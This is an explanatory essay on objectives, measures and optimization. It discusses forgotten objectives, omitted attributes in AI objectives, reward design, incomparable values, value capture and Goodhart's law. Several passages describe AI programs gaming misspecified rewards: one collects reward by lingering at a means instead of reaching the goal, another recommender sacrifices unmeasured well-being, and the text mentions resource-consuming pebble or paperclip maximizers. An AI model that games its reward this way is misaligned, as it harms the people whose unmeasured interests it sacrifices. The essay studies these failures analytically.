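Bond and colleagues say participants omitted "nearly half" of the relevant objectives, but the averages come to slightly more than half. Many of the forgotten objectives were important. In the first group, 71 per cent missed at least one of what they later ranked as their top five. The second group ranked their objectives about a week later, so that they would be less likely to remember which had been their own. In that group, 79 per cent missed at least one of their top five, and 35 per cent missed the most important one. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think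 about their lists. On average, they rated the objectives they had forgotten at 6.8 out of 9, against 7.4 for those they had remembered.

People may tick too many objectives when someone hands them a list. To check for careless rating, the researchers included an invented objective, mentoring other employees, which received an average rating of only 2.9. But they added it after the ticking, so it can't show that people ticked only what mattered to them. The master list may also have given some students new objectives instead of reminding them of old ones, just as seeing a job advertised in her father's town might make a student want to live there. That would weaken the claim that people forget their objectives, but it wouldn't make it any easier to write down a complete objective in advance.

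Keeney also found large gaps outside the laboratory. In 1995 he helped Seagate, which made disc drives, to set objectives for its new software company. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, which the managers agreed represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half.

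None of this shows that shorter lists lead to worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't separate ends from means. A student comparing internships may lose nothing by forgetting to list "helps me make good networking contacts" if contacts matter to her only because they lead to a good job.

Adding a means to the objective can even do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a long spell in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 1,000 and each round takes 200 steps, or about 5 a step. If a designer mistakenly gives the means a twentieth of that reward, a program can get 50 a step by staying at the means, and it never goes on to the goal. Likewise, a student who gave herself points for making contacts could go on collecting them and never take a job.

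### How bad an omission can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an objective is certain to do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a program an objective that mentions only some of them, and the program improves that objective for as long as it can.

Their example is a website that recommends things to read or watch. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is very hard. The designers choose to have the program maximize only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, which the example represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes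 to add up to no more than 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Program's score | Total the designers care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the designers gain, because revenue and engagement were low and easy to raise. After the second row, each additional point of revenue or engagement lowers diversity or well-being by more than a point. The program continues because its own score is still rising, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

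The paper's first theorem generalizes the last row. If the program settles on a final state, every attribute that its objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the program could trade some of it for more of the attributes that the objective includes.

The harm from leaving something out of an objective depends on how low its value can fall. Suppose designers care about the total w + b, where w is watch time and b is well-being. Watch time can't be negative, and w² + b can't exceed 100. If well-being can't fall below zero, a program that maximizes watch time alone reaches w = 10, for a total of 10. If well-being can fall to −300, watch time reaches 20 and the total is −280. If it can fall to −2,400, watch time reaches 50 and the total is −2,350.

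The second theorem gives the general conditions for this. More of each attribute must be better for the person and must use up some of what is available. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, however low, optimizing the objective brings utility to or below that level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition about changing the world, the guarantee fails for at least some incomplete objectives.

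The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all attributes use up the same resources. This excludes omitted attributes that need no resources or that rise along with the listed ones. If livelier discussion improved both engagement and well-being, a program that counted only engagement might help well-being for a long time. The theorem also assumes an optimizer with a great deal of freedom. A tenant who forgets about noise and takes the cheaper of two flats may get the noisier one, but her preference for low rent can't make that flat any noisier. The same omission is more dangerous when the optimizer has more options to search.

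### Complete, repaired and learned objectives

If the tenant's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a utility function exists that reflects everything she cares about, including the morning sun. A decision theorist can therefore reply that nothing need be left out, which is a good answer for someone who only wants to describe her choices as maximizing. But before a computer can maximize the function, somebody has to construct it from her comparisons. She has to compare options as someone has described them to her, and descriptions leave things out too. Dantzig recalls Stigler's worry about what to count as an apple, since the vitamin C in 100 grams ranged from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety. She may also have no preference yet between flats of a kind she has never imagined.

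A more practical reply is to repair omissions as they turn up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work in their model if the person checks on the program at short intervals and lets it pursue only the attributes she most wants more of at that point, given the resources they require. In the website example, she starts with revenue and engagement and stops when all four attributes are at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. The method requires that the program waste nothing and change the world slowly enough for her to keep up. If the program might destroy a lot of well-being for a little revenue, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

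But this model assumes that the person always knows how much she cares about all four attributes, including those she hasn't told the program about. If she has forgotten well-being, she won't notice when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a program that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but they call it difficult to protect "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". So a person can leave out the same things again when she decides what to check. The Dantzigs could repair the diet because anyone can see that 200 bouillon cubes are too many, but a diet short of vitamin B12 looks sensible, and the symptoms can take years to appear.

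Repairing an objective is still very useful when people face the same problem repeatedly. *'Stigler's diet problem' directory* lists a 1980 paper on a minimum-cost diet with palatability added. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) describes how extensions of Stigler's problem have influenced dieticians looking for cheap and wholesome diets. Decades of complaints about a model can teach people what to put in it, but someone choosing an internship gets only one or two tries.

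The remaining reply is that nobody has to write the objective, because a computer can learn it from people's choices between two options, their behaviour, or their corrections. This answers much of the third step of the narrowing argument. Anne Dantzig could have rejected a menu without being able to say why, and the computer could still have learned from her rejection.

It deals less well with options that nobody has judged. Suppose she had compared a hundred pairs of ordinary menus and liked soup with one bouillon cube better than soup with none, and two better than one. A program that fitted a straight line to her answers would still rank a menu with 200 cubes in the soup first. Someone could correct the program by showing her that menu, but that would again be a repair, and it would depend on her seeing the problem. Choosing which menus to show her, and what to tell her about them, would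 also narrow the objective before she answered any questions.

### Calculating and reflecting

Barry Schwartz and Richard Schuldenfrei think these difficulties count against calculation as a standard for good decisions, not just as a description of how people decide. In the extract from *Choose Wisely* that Behavioral Scientist published, Schwartz works out the expected utility of a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 100 in good weather and 10 in rain, and the chance of good weather is 80 per cent, so its expected utility is 82. To use that number, someone has to decide what to compare the beach with, which features of the day matter and how to express them all in a common form, if that is possible. Rational choice theory doesn't cover how to make these choices. Schwartz argues that the calculation can't start until the decision has been framed, though psychologists often treat framing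 as a source of error.

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, makes a related argument in *The Irrational Decision* (2026), a history of how mathematical optimization and statistics came to define what counts as rational. He accepts that these methods have worked well for tasks like speeding up computers and testing drugs, but he objects to treating them as the model for messier human problems.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, says in "The Realities of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis" (2015) that every formal analysis depends on ethical judgements about its terms and scientific judgements about how to carry it out. He thinks analysis can still help people who understand the limits these judgements create, especially if they and the analysts work out the terms together.

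All of them agree that someone has to use judgement before the arithmetic begins. They differ over how far people should defer to the result, and whether people would do better to rely on reflection. Schwartz admits that no rules clearly separate intelligent reflection from the unintelligent kind. Bond and colleagues' students had a week to reflect on their internships and still left out more than half of what they later called relevant. In 1978 experiments that Bond and colleagues cite, Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people shown diagrams of the reasons a car might not start were similarly insensitive to what the diagrams left out. Reflection also narrows an objective, and without a written list other people have more trouble spotting what is missing.

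But the master list helped the students without anyone multiplying or maximizing anything. The studies support writing objectives down and showing them to other people, which Schwartz and Schuldenfrei could accept, more than they support choosing whatever scores highest. Anne Dantzig did something in between. When she had had enough of the computer's menus, she told her husband, "There are some good ideas there that I can use," and put him on a diet she devised, on which he lost 22 pounds.

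## Whether an objective has to be a number

Anne Dantzig could tell a good menu from a bad one without scoring either, but her husband's computer needed a score for every menu. The claim that people must quantify an objective before they can optimize it applies much more to the computer than to her.

### What a ranking can do

Suppose the landlord of the near flat has raised the rent. Our tenant now has to choose between £900 a month with a 50-minute commute and £1,200 a month with a 20-minute one. The near flat costs £300 more and saves 30 minutes each way, so the choice depends on whether a minute off her commute is worth more than £10 a month to her. If she visits both flats and prefers the near one, an observer can infer that it is, though she never had to work that out herself.

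She could choose among thirty flats in the same way, comparing the first with the second, keeping the better one, comparing that with the third, and so on. If her ranking is complete and transitive, she will have found the best flat after 29 comparisons. This makes her an optimizer in process, without using any numbers. A theorist can add numbers afterwards by counting, for each flat, how many of the thirty it is at least as good as. Such numbers are called ordinal because only their order matters.

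With infinitely many options, even a complete ranking may have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic order, which works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose the tenant would pay any rent to shorten her commute by even a second, and uses rent only to break ties. Suppose also that commutes can take any value from 20 to 50 minutes and rents any value from £900 to £1,200. No function can give her higher numbers for the flats she prefers:

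1. For each length of commute, she prefers the flat at £900 to the flat at £1,200. The function must give the cheaper flat a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two.
2. A shorter commute wins whatever the rent, so the gaps for different commutes can't overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. So each commute has a fraction that belongs to no other.
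4. One can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, but no list can include every length of time between 20 and 50 minutes. There aren't enough fractions to go round.

She can still optimize, by finding the flats with the shortest commute and taking the cheapest of them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses lexicographic order, the kind of ranking she has, as an example of a preference that no single number can represent. That is true only when the quantities vary continuously, which they don't in a list of actual flats. If commutes come in whole minutes and rents in whole pounds below £10,000, then 10,000 × minutes + rent reproduces her ranking exactly, with the lowest total as the best.

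### When nothing is best

The tenant often has no complete ranking of the flats. She may know that she wants low rent and a short commute without knowing how much of one she would give up for the other. She can still rule some flats out.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Far | £900 | 50 minutes |
| Middle | £1,100 | 40 minutes |
| By the station | £1,200 | 30 minutes |
| Near | £1,200 | 20 minutes |

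The near flat costs the same as the flat by the station and has a shorter commute, so she can drop the flat by the station. The other three are Pareto-optimal (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), which means that for each of them, no other flat is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. She has narrowed the choice without comparing pounds with minutes, but she still has three flats to choose from.

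If she puts a fixed price on each minute and adds it to the rent, she will never take the middle flat, because it beats the far flat only if a minute is worth more than £20 and the near flat only if a minute is worth less than £5. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums always miss options of this kind, and they count this against using a single number. But she could choose the middle flat using a different formula. She could measure how far each rent is above the lowest as a share of the £300 range, do the same for commutes over the 30-minute range, then add the squares of the two shares and take the flat with the lowest total. The far and near flats both get 1, and the middle flat gets 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/9. So someone who dislikes extremes can still have a numerical objective, as long as it isn't a weighted sum.

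The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, separates a best option from one that nothing beats. A best option is at least as good as every other. If the tenant can't rank the near flat against the far one, neither is best. But nothing beats either of them, which makes both what Sen calls maximal. He calls choosing such an option maximizing, and reserves "optimal" for the best. (Elsewhere in this subject, "maximize" usually means getting the highest score.)

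Sen cares about the difference partly because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The tenant's current lease will run out whether or not she has decided. In an old philosophical story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. It only needed to notice that both were better than starving. In *Reason and Justice*, a revised version of a 2016 lecture, Sen says that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying the best option.

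With a finite number of options, at least one is maximal unless the tenant's strict preferences form a cycle. But this standard may rule out very little. If she cares about ten things, a flat that is better than every other flat on one of them is Pareto-optimal, even if it is dreadful on the other nine.

### Where numbers become necessary

Numbers start to matter when a tenant has to choose by a rule instead of looking at each flat. For example, a website that sorts flats by rent and commute together needs a figure for how much extra rent is worth paying to save a minute of commuting.

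Choosing under risk also requires more than a ranking. Suppose she ranks the near flat first, the far flat second and her present room last, and she can either take the far flat for certain or toss a coin between the near flat and her room. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, the two options are equally good. If they are 300, 2 and 1, she should toss the coin, and if they are 3, 2.9 and 1, she should take the far flat. All three sets of numbers fit her ranking. To decide, she needs to know how much better one home is than another, which von Neumann and Morgenstern measure with gambles.

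Handing the choice to someone else raises a similar problem. If the tenant's brother views flats for her and phones about each one, she can still compare them herself, but if he has to sign on the spot, he needs instructions. With "the shortest commute for at most £1,200", she doesn't have to put a price on commuting time, but he would turn down a flat next door to her office at £1,205. "Pay up to £10 more for each minute saved" avoids that mistake, but she has to decide how much a minute is worth to her.

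The need for a single number is strictest when engineers train a neural network by gradient. The network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. For each parameter, the training program calculates the slope, which is how much a small change would raise or lower the score, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve the score. A ranking alone has no slope to calculate. With two separate scores, a change that raises one may lower the other. An engineer can limit training to changes that improve both, but when none are left, she has to weight the scores to go further.

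People who supply judgements don't have to think in numbers. They can say which of two answers is better, and engineers can then fit scores to their choices, often with the formula containing β from the discussion of inferring what people want. Other methods use only comparisons, such as keeping whichever of two versions does better, as a plant breeder might. Each trial then gives much less information than a slope would.

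*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives a recent example of choosing a weight. It concerns programs that search for information in order to answer questions. Each attempt gets one mark from 0 to 1 for the answer and another from 0 to 1 for progress in finding the relevant material, and the program trains on

*reward = answer mark + 0.25 × retrieval mark*

With a weight of 0.25, a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but the bonus can reverse the order of closer answers. An answer marked 0.6 with no retrieval progress gets 0.6, while an answer marked 0.5 with full progress gets 0.75. Before choosing this weight, the researchers tried several on 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five, and measured how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts. The bonus also helps when all five answers in a group get the same mark, because the marks alone would give the program nothing to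 learn from. The weight is a practical compromise, and no one could work it out from the idea of a good answer.

### One reward or several

AI researchers have argued over whether maximizing a single number is enough to produce intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward and learns to act in ways that earn more of it over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack and defence, though nobody rewarded it for either.

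This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce complicated skills, at least in board games. It doesn't show that a single number can express everything people want, which Silver and colleagues treat as a separate claim. They also think that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. If so, a program could become very capable by pursuing a number that reflects hardly anything people care about. They imagine a program that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and ends up building new technologies or founding a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this example alarming and compare it with a thought experiment in which a machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

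Vamplew and colleagues also dispute the biology. Natural selection may favour only reproduction, but the animals it produces have separate drives for food, water, company and relief from pain. The body even tracks salt through several signals, in the mouth, gut and blood. Some brain regions may compare values on a common scale, but food counts for more on it when the animal is hungry. This is decent evidence against one fixed reward for each outcome. A defender can reply that the function should include hunger, much as the tenant's should include her father's health.

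The program they recommend learns a separate score for each objective and then trades the scores off when it acts. They suggest that a utility function could make this trade-off, so the program may still combine the scores into a single number when it chooses. But people can see the trade-off and change it without retraining the program. The program can also leave the decision to people when the trade-off is unfamiliar. They give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Their practical case for keeping objectives separate is stronger than their case that no single number could represent them.

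Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take up the claim that Silver and colleagues set aside. Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had proposed that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, meaning sequences of what a program observes and does. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth is that putting the same experience in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor, γ, which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that experience. The value of a history then works out as

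*value = reward for the first step + γ × value of the rest*

Someone who wants variety at dinner breaks the fifth condition. Suppose she likes pasta and curry equally, but doesn't want either two nights running. After pasta on Monday, she prefers curry on Tuesday. But the formula adds the reward for Monday's pasta to γ times the value of Tuesday's dinner, and that value is the same for pasta and curry, so the totals are equal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that there are tasks no reward of this kind can express, and gave algorithms for identifying them. Letting the program observe more, in this case what she ate yesterday, often fixes the problem. If a person meets only the first four conditions, some reward still fits her preferences, but it may depend on her entire history, which the program would have to remember.

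Limits on averages violate an earlier condition, independence. Suppose the tenant wants the lowest rent she can get with an average commute of at most 45 minutes, where the average is over the possible results of a lottery. She prefers the near flat to the far one, because the far flat exceeds the limit. Now suppose each option is replaced by a lottery with an equal chance of that option or the near flat. The first lottery always gives her the near flat, at £1,200. The second has an average commute of 35 minutes and an average rent of £1,050, so she prefers it. Her preference has reversed even though both options were mixed with the same thing, so no expected-utility function can represent it.

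The theorem specifies exactly which assumptions researchers need, but it can't establish that people's goals satisfy them. One assumption is completeness. Bowling and colleagues note that being equally happy with an apple or a banana differs from having no preference between them at all, and completeness allows only the first.

### The £10 discount

Philosophers have argued that people, or the values they care about, often fail to meet this condition. Suppose that after much thought the tenant judges neither the £900 far flat nor the £1,200 near flat better, and the landlord of the far flat then cuts the rent to £890.

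1. Neither the far flat at £900 nor the near flat is better than the other.
2. The far flat at £890 is better than the far flat at £900.
3. The far flat at £890 is still not better than the near flat.
4. If the far flat at £900 and the near flat were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they aren't equally good, and neither is better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument in *The possibility of parity* (2002), though versions of it go back to the 1950s. Thornley's tenant likewise had no preference between a flat and a cottage, even after a discount on one of them.

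Anyone who accepts the third premise has to deny that the tenant has an exact price for a minute. If a minute were worth exactly £10 to her, the two flats would tie when the far one cost £900, and the discount would break the tie. Perhaps she can say only that a minute is worth between £8 and £12. Thirty minutes are then worth between £240 and £360, and an extra rent of either £300 or £310 falls inside that range. The far flat is clearly better only if its rent drops below £840, and the near flat only if the far one costs more than £960. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representing incomplete preferences this way, with a range of utilities or several separate ones instead of a single number.

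The philosopher Joseph Raz used a harder example than money and minutes, the choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz concludes that the two can't be compared. He calls them incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers use the word more loosely, applying it whenever we can't put a number on how much better one thing is, even if we can rank the two.

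The argument may show only that people don't know which option is better. The tenant hasn't lived in either flat, and a month in each might show her which is better. This explanation is plausible for many real decisions, but less so if £10 still makes no difference to her after those two months.

The philosopher John Broome and others explain the case by vagueness instead. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle the question, because "bald" has no exact boundary. "Better" may have borderline cases too. One of the three relations would then hold between the two careers, but it would be indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Broome makes the stronger claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but he relies on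 a principle to which critics have offered several counterexamples.

Chang rejects the assumption that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways for two things to compare. She proposes a fourth relation, being on a par. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different to be equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. Chang then considers a line of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo. She thinks that such a small difference can't make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the one before him was comparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

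Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so a single grain ends up counting as a heap. The objection seems right to me, or at least strong enough that the line of sculptors can't establish parity on its own.

The tenant's choice between the flats can't settle this dispute, because every explanation predicts that £10 won't sway her and that she will take the far flat if it gets cheap enough. The explanations also all imply that she doesn't know the exact price she puts on a minute. They differ on whether such a price exists, which matters a good deal to someone building a machine to choose for her.

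### Machines that ask

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognize when options are on a par and to involve people at that point. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports her view that most AI systems today are built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, she says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts value, and that acting on the distortion at scale amounts to misalignment. For example, a letting website that values everyone's minutes at exactly £10 will put the £890 flat above the near flat for every visitor, including the many who would have been just as happy with the reverse order.

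Parity is awkward to program because it isn't transitive. The far flat at £900 is on a par with the near flat, and the near flat is on a par with the far flat at £890, but the far flat is better at £890 than at £900. So a machine can't sort flats into groups of equals and then rank the groups. It has to record how each pair compares, or use something like the range from £8 to £12 and ask the tenant whenever the range doesn't decide between two flats.

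That machine would ask the same questions whether the tenant's price was vague, unknown or missing. Chang thinks the difference still matters. In her view, uncertainty, indeterminacy or incomparability between the options always permits a machine to toss a coin, but parity never does, though other reasons such as saving time might. When options are on a par, she thinks the person should commit to one instead. Someone who doesn't share her view of parity may wonder why a coin toss is acceptable when two careers are incomparable but not when they are on a par.

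In practice, if the tenant has an exact price that the machine doesn't know, observing more of her choices should narrow the range. If she has none, the range may never narrow to one figure, and a machine that keeps searching for one will eventually report a figure that reflects its fitting method rather than her preferences. In the abstract of a talk, Chang claims that no amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback can achieve alignment, given the nature of human values. That claim is too strong without further argument, since a program could also learn from people's refusals to rank two options. Her objection is more convincing against the usual practice of fitting one score to everything.

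### Agreeing on a common measure

People can also create a price for the tenant's time because they need one. Suppose she is moving in with a partner who works across the city, and they can't agree on a flat. They settle on £10 a minute for both of them, a figure they chose rather than discovered, and from then on they rank flats by the total.

In "Commensuration as a Social Process" (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define commensuration as turning different qualities into a common metric, as prices and cost-benefit ratios do. They treat it as work that people do, usually through institutions, rather than as a fact about the qualities themselves. Commensuration lets people who have never met compare distant things and coordinate. It also makes it easy to ignore whatever the metric leaves out, and it shifts power towards those who choose the metric.

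Refusing to put different values on a common scale can also be a social act. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai people of Fort McDowell. Federal planners compared the alternatives in a common framework, but many Yavapai would not treat the land as something money could replace. Their refusal was partly a statement about who they were. An analyst who estimated how much money would change their minds would have misunderstood them.

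Refusing to set a price is different from lacking an exact one. The tenant and her partner might settle on an exact price for a minute if they found it convenient, and neither would feel that they had betrayed anything. A parent who refuses to name a price for a child would still refuse if there were a better way to measure it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that learning a reward function from people suits only narrow tasks and settings where those people are willing to put their values on one scale. Elsewhere, they want researchers to model how people decide whether to do that at all. The couple could reasonably let a program sort flats by their £10 rule, but it would be a mistake to apply the same rate to the time they spend visiting her father.

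## What changes when people take a measure as their goal

The couple can forget their £10 rule once they sign a lease, but other measures are harder to stop using. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a simple measure can replace what someone originally cared about, and explains the measure's appeal by comparing it with the goals people take up in games. His book *The Score* (2026) develops the comparison.

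### Goals that last an evening

Suppose the couple play Go, a board game in which each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. The tenant badly wants territory for an hour, then stops wanting it when they put the stones away. If territory had been all she wanted, she could have looked for a weaker opponent. On Nguyen's account, she was engaged in striving play, which means she took up the goal for the sake of the struggle. An achievement player, by contrast, wants the result. Henderson explains in *The games we want to be playing* that such a player sees no point in a game unless winning is at least likely.

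Nguyen thinks games are a relief, "an existential balm", because ordinary values are hard to state, conflict with one another and leave people unsure whether they have lived up to them. A player knows exactly what she is trying to do and how well she has done it.

Games also nearly meet the conditions Gary Klein set for optimizing. The rules define the goal, often as a number, and list the legal moves, and the goal stays the same until the game ends. A Go player who compares moves by how much territory they should bring is about as close as people get to being optimizers in how they choose, though she can't search every possible line of play. Players also keep some control over the goal. A father playing his small daughter may see the winning move and not play it, because he sat down to give her a good time.

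### When the score stays

A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily total. Nguyen guesses they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

He calls this value capture. Someone starts with values that are rich or still unformed. She then encounters an explicit version of them in her surroundings, usually simplified and often in numbers. That version comes to dominate her decisions in the part of her life it covers, without her adapting it to her own case. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he describes the last stage as the point where "the simplified version takes over".

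People can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may aim for a daily number of steps, ask herself after a few months whether she feels better, and change the target if she doesn't. Steps are a proxy that she controls. Capture can also be hard to notice, as when a scholar sincerely says she cares about truth but judges each of her papers by how often other people cite it.

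Nguyen's argument that capture does harm runs roughly as follows:

1. People's lives go better when their values fit their own temperament and circumstances.
2. They find values that fit by living under them for a while, noticing whether they feel engaged or bored, and making adjustments.
3. Large institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere and add together.
4. Such measures have to leave out whatever takes local knowledge to judge, and individuals can't adjust them.
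5. A captured person takes over one of these measures unchanged and lets it dominate her decisions.
6. So she gives up the adjusting, and her values will probably fit her worse.

His example for the second premise is his own rock climbing. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and he was miserable when he tried to work his way up the grades. He enjoyed himself once he began looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them delicately. His example for the fourth premise comes from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it easily, but he can't tell from the acreage whether a family can live on the land.

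The conclusion doesn't depend on anyone being forced to adopt a measure. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and Nguyen accepts that the tradeoff is sometimes worthwhile. The second premise is the most doubtful. Boredom may be a good sign that someone has picked the wrong hobby, but a medical student who finds anatomy dull still needs to learn it. A manager who feels most engaged when promoting his friends will get no warning from his own experience. The argument concerns how well a value suits the person or group that holds it, but some outside standards exist to protect everybody else.

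C. Thi Nguyen's *The Score* asks why scores that delight people in games make them miserable elsewhere. Part of the reason is that people can't easily opt out of the scores in the rest of life, according to a set of reader's notes titled *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*. In an interview for Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says he worries that people stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them. 99% Invisible's *The Score* describes how this happened to him. He absorbed his profession's rankings from the way colleagues talked, grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left philosophy, and recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity. So people can sometimes stop treating a measure as their goal, though Nguyen had spent ten years in the profession by the time he did.

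### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell stated in 1976, also covers damage to the activity being measured. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decision-making, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

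Suppose a law school has 200 graduates, of whom 150 work as lawyers and 30 in shops or salons. The school has heard only from the lawyers, so it reports that 75 per cent have jobs. Then a magazine starts using the figure to rank schools, and the careers staff phone the remaining graduates and report 90 per cent. Nobody has lied, but the figure is no longer a fair guide to how many graduates work as lawyers, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the staff made those calls in hours they used to spend advising students, the school is also slightly worse at finding people jobs, as Campbell's law predicts.

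Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes, neither law is a theorem, and both have exceptions. Both can also hold without value capture. For example, the careers staff may think the ranking is idiotic and make the calls only because the dean told them to.

### What the law schools changed

That example simplifies a real case. In *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the sociologists Wendy Espeland, who also studied the Arizona dam, and Michael Sauder examined the law school rankings published by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They interviewed more than 200 students, deans and other administrators, and read what applicants wrote to each other online.

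As Nguyen retells their findings, law schools once had different missions. Some trained researchers, some trained corporate lawyers, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and talked to people. Many worked out what they wanted from a legal career by doing this. Once the magazine ranked the schools, most applicants chose largely by rank. A school that followed an unusual mission fell in the ranking and quickly lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their original missions.

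The schools' changes followed the formula closely:

| What the magazine counted | What many schools did |
|---|---|
| New students' test scores and grades | Favoured high scorers over applicants with other strengths, and spent more scholarship money on attracting them |
| Full-time students' scores only, until it changed its formula | Moved some lower scorers into part-time programmes |
| Graduates in work | Shifted careers staff from advising students to tracking down graduates |
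| Reputation among other law schools | Sent brochures to the people who filled in the survey |

The magazine used the median test score, so if a school wants to keep its median at 165, admitting an applicant with 164 hurts it as much as admitting one with 150. An admissions officer could easily turn down someone with 164 and ten years' experience of legal aid work in favour of someone with 166 and no such experience.

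Admissions figures from 1996 to 2003 support the interviews. Changes in rank affected both where applicants went and whom schools admitted, even though many of the differences that caused those changes were small and random. A school's intake then affected its next rank, so a chance fall could help to make its lower rank permanent.

Fixing the formula helped only to a point. According to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the magazine and the American Bar Association tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder said that whenever the magazine tries to improve its measures, "people find ways to game the measures". Schools can't easily leave the law school ranking either. Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating with it in 2022, but the magazine kept ranking them from public data.

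Nguyen thinks the administrators may only have been responding to incentives, but he counts the students as a clear case of capture because most of them seemed to care about rank directly. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that behaviour changed, because employers also look at rank, and a student who only wanted a good job would have chosen in much the same way. His example of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries, separates capture from a response to incentives a little better. The committee behind the index warned loudly that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became eager to climb it, even though no reward depended on their place. But they may have wanted to avoid embarrassment at home, which is also an incentive.

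### What the measures are good for

The hide in Porter's story also allows favoritism, because whoever judges how much land supports a family can be generous to his cousin, and an outsider can't easily check. Acres are a cruder measure, but anyone with a measuring chain can check them.

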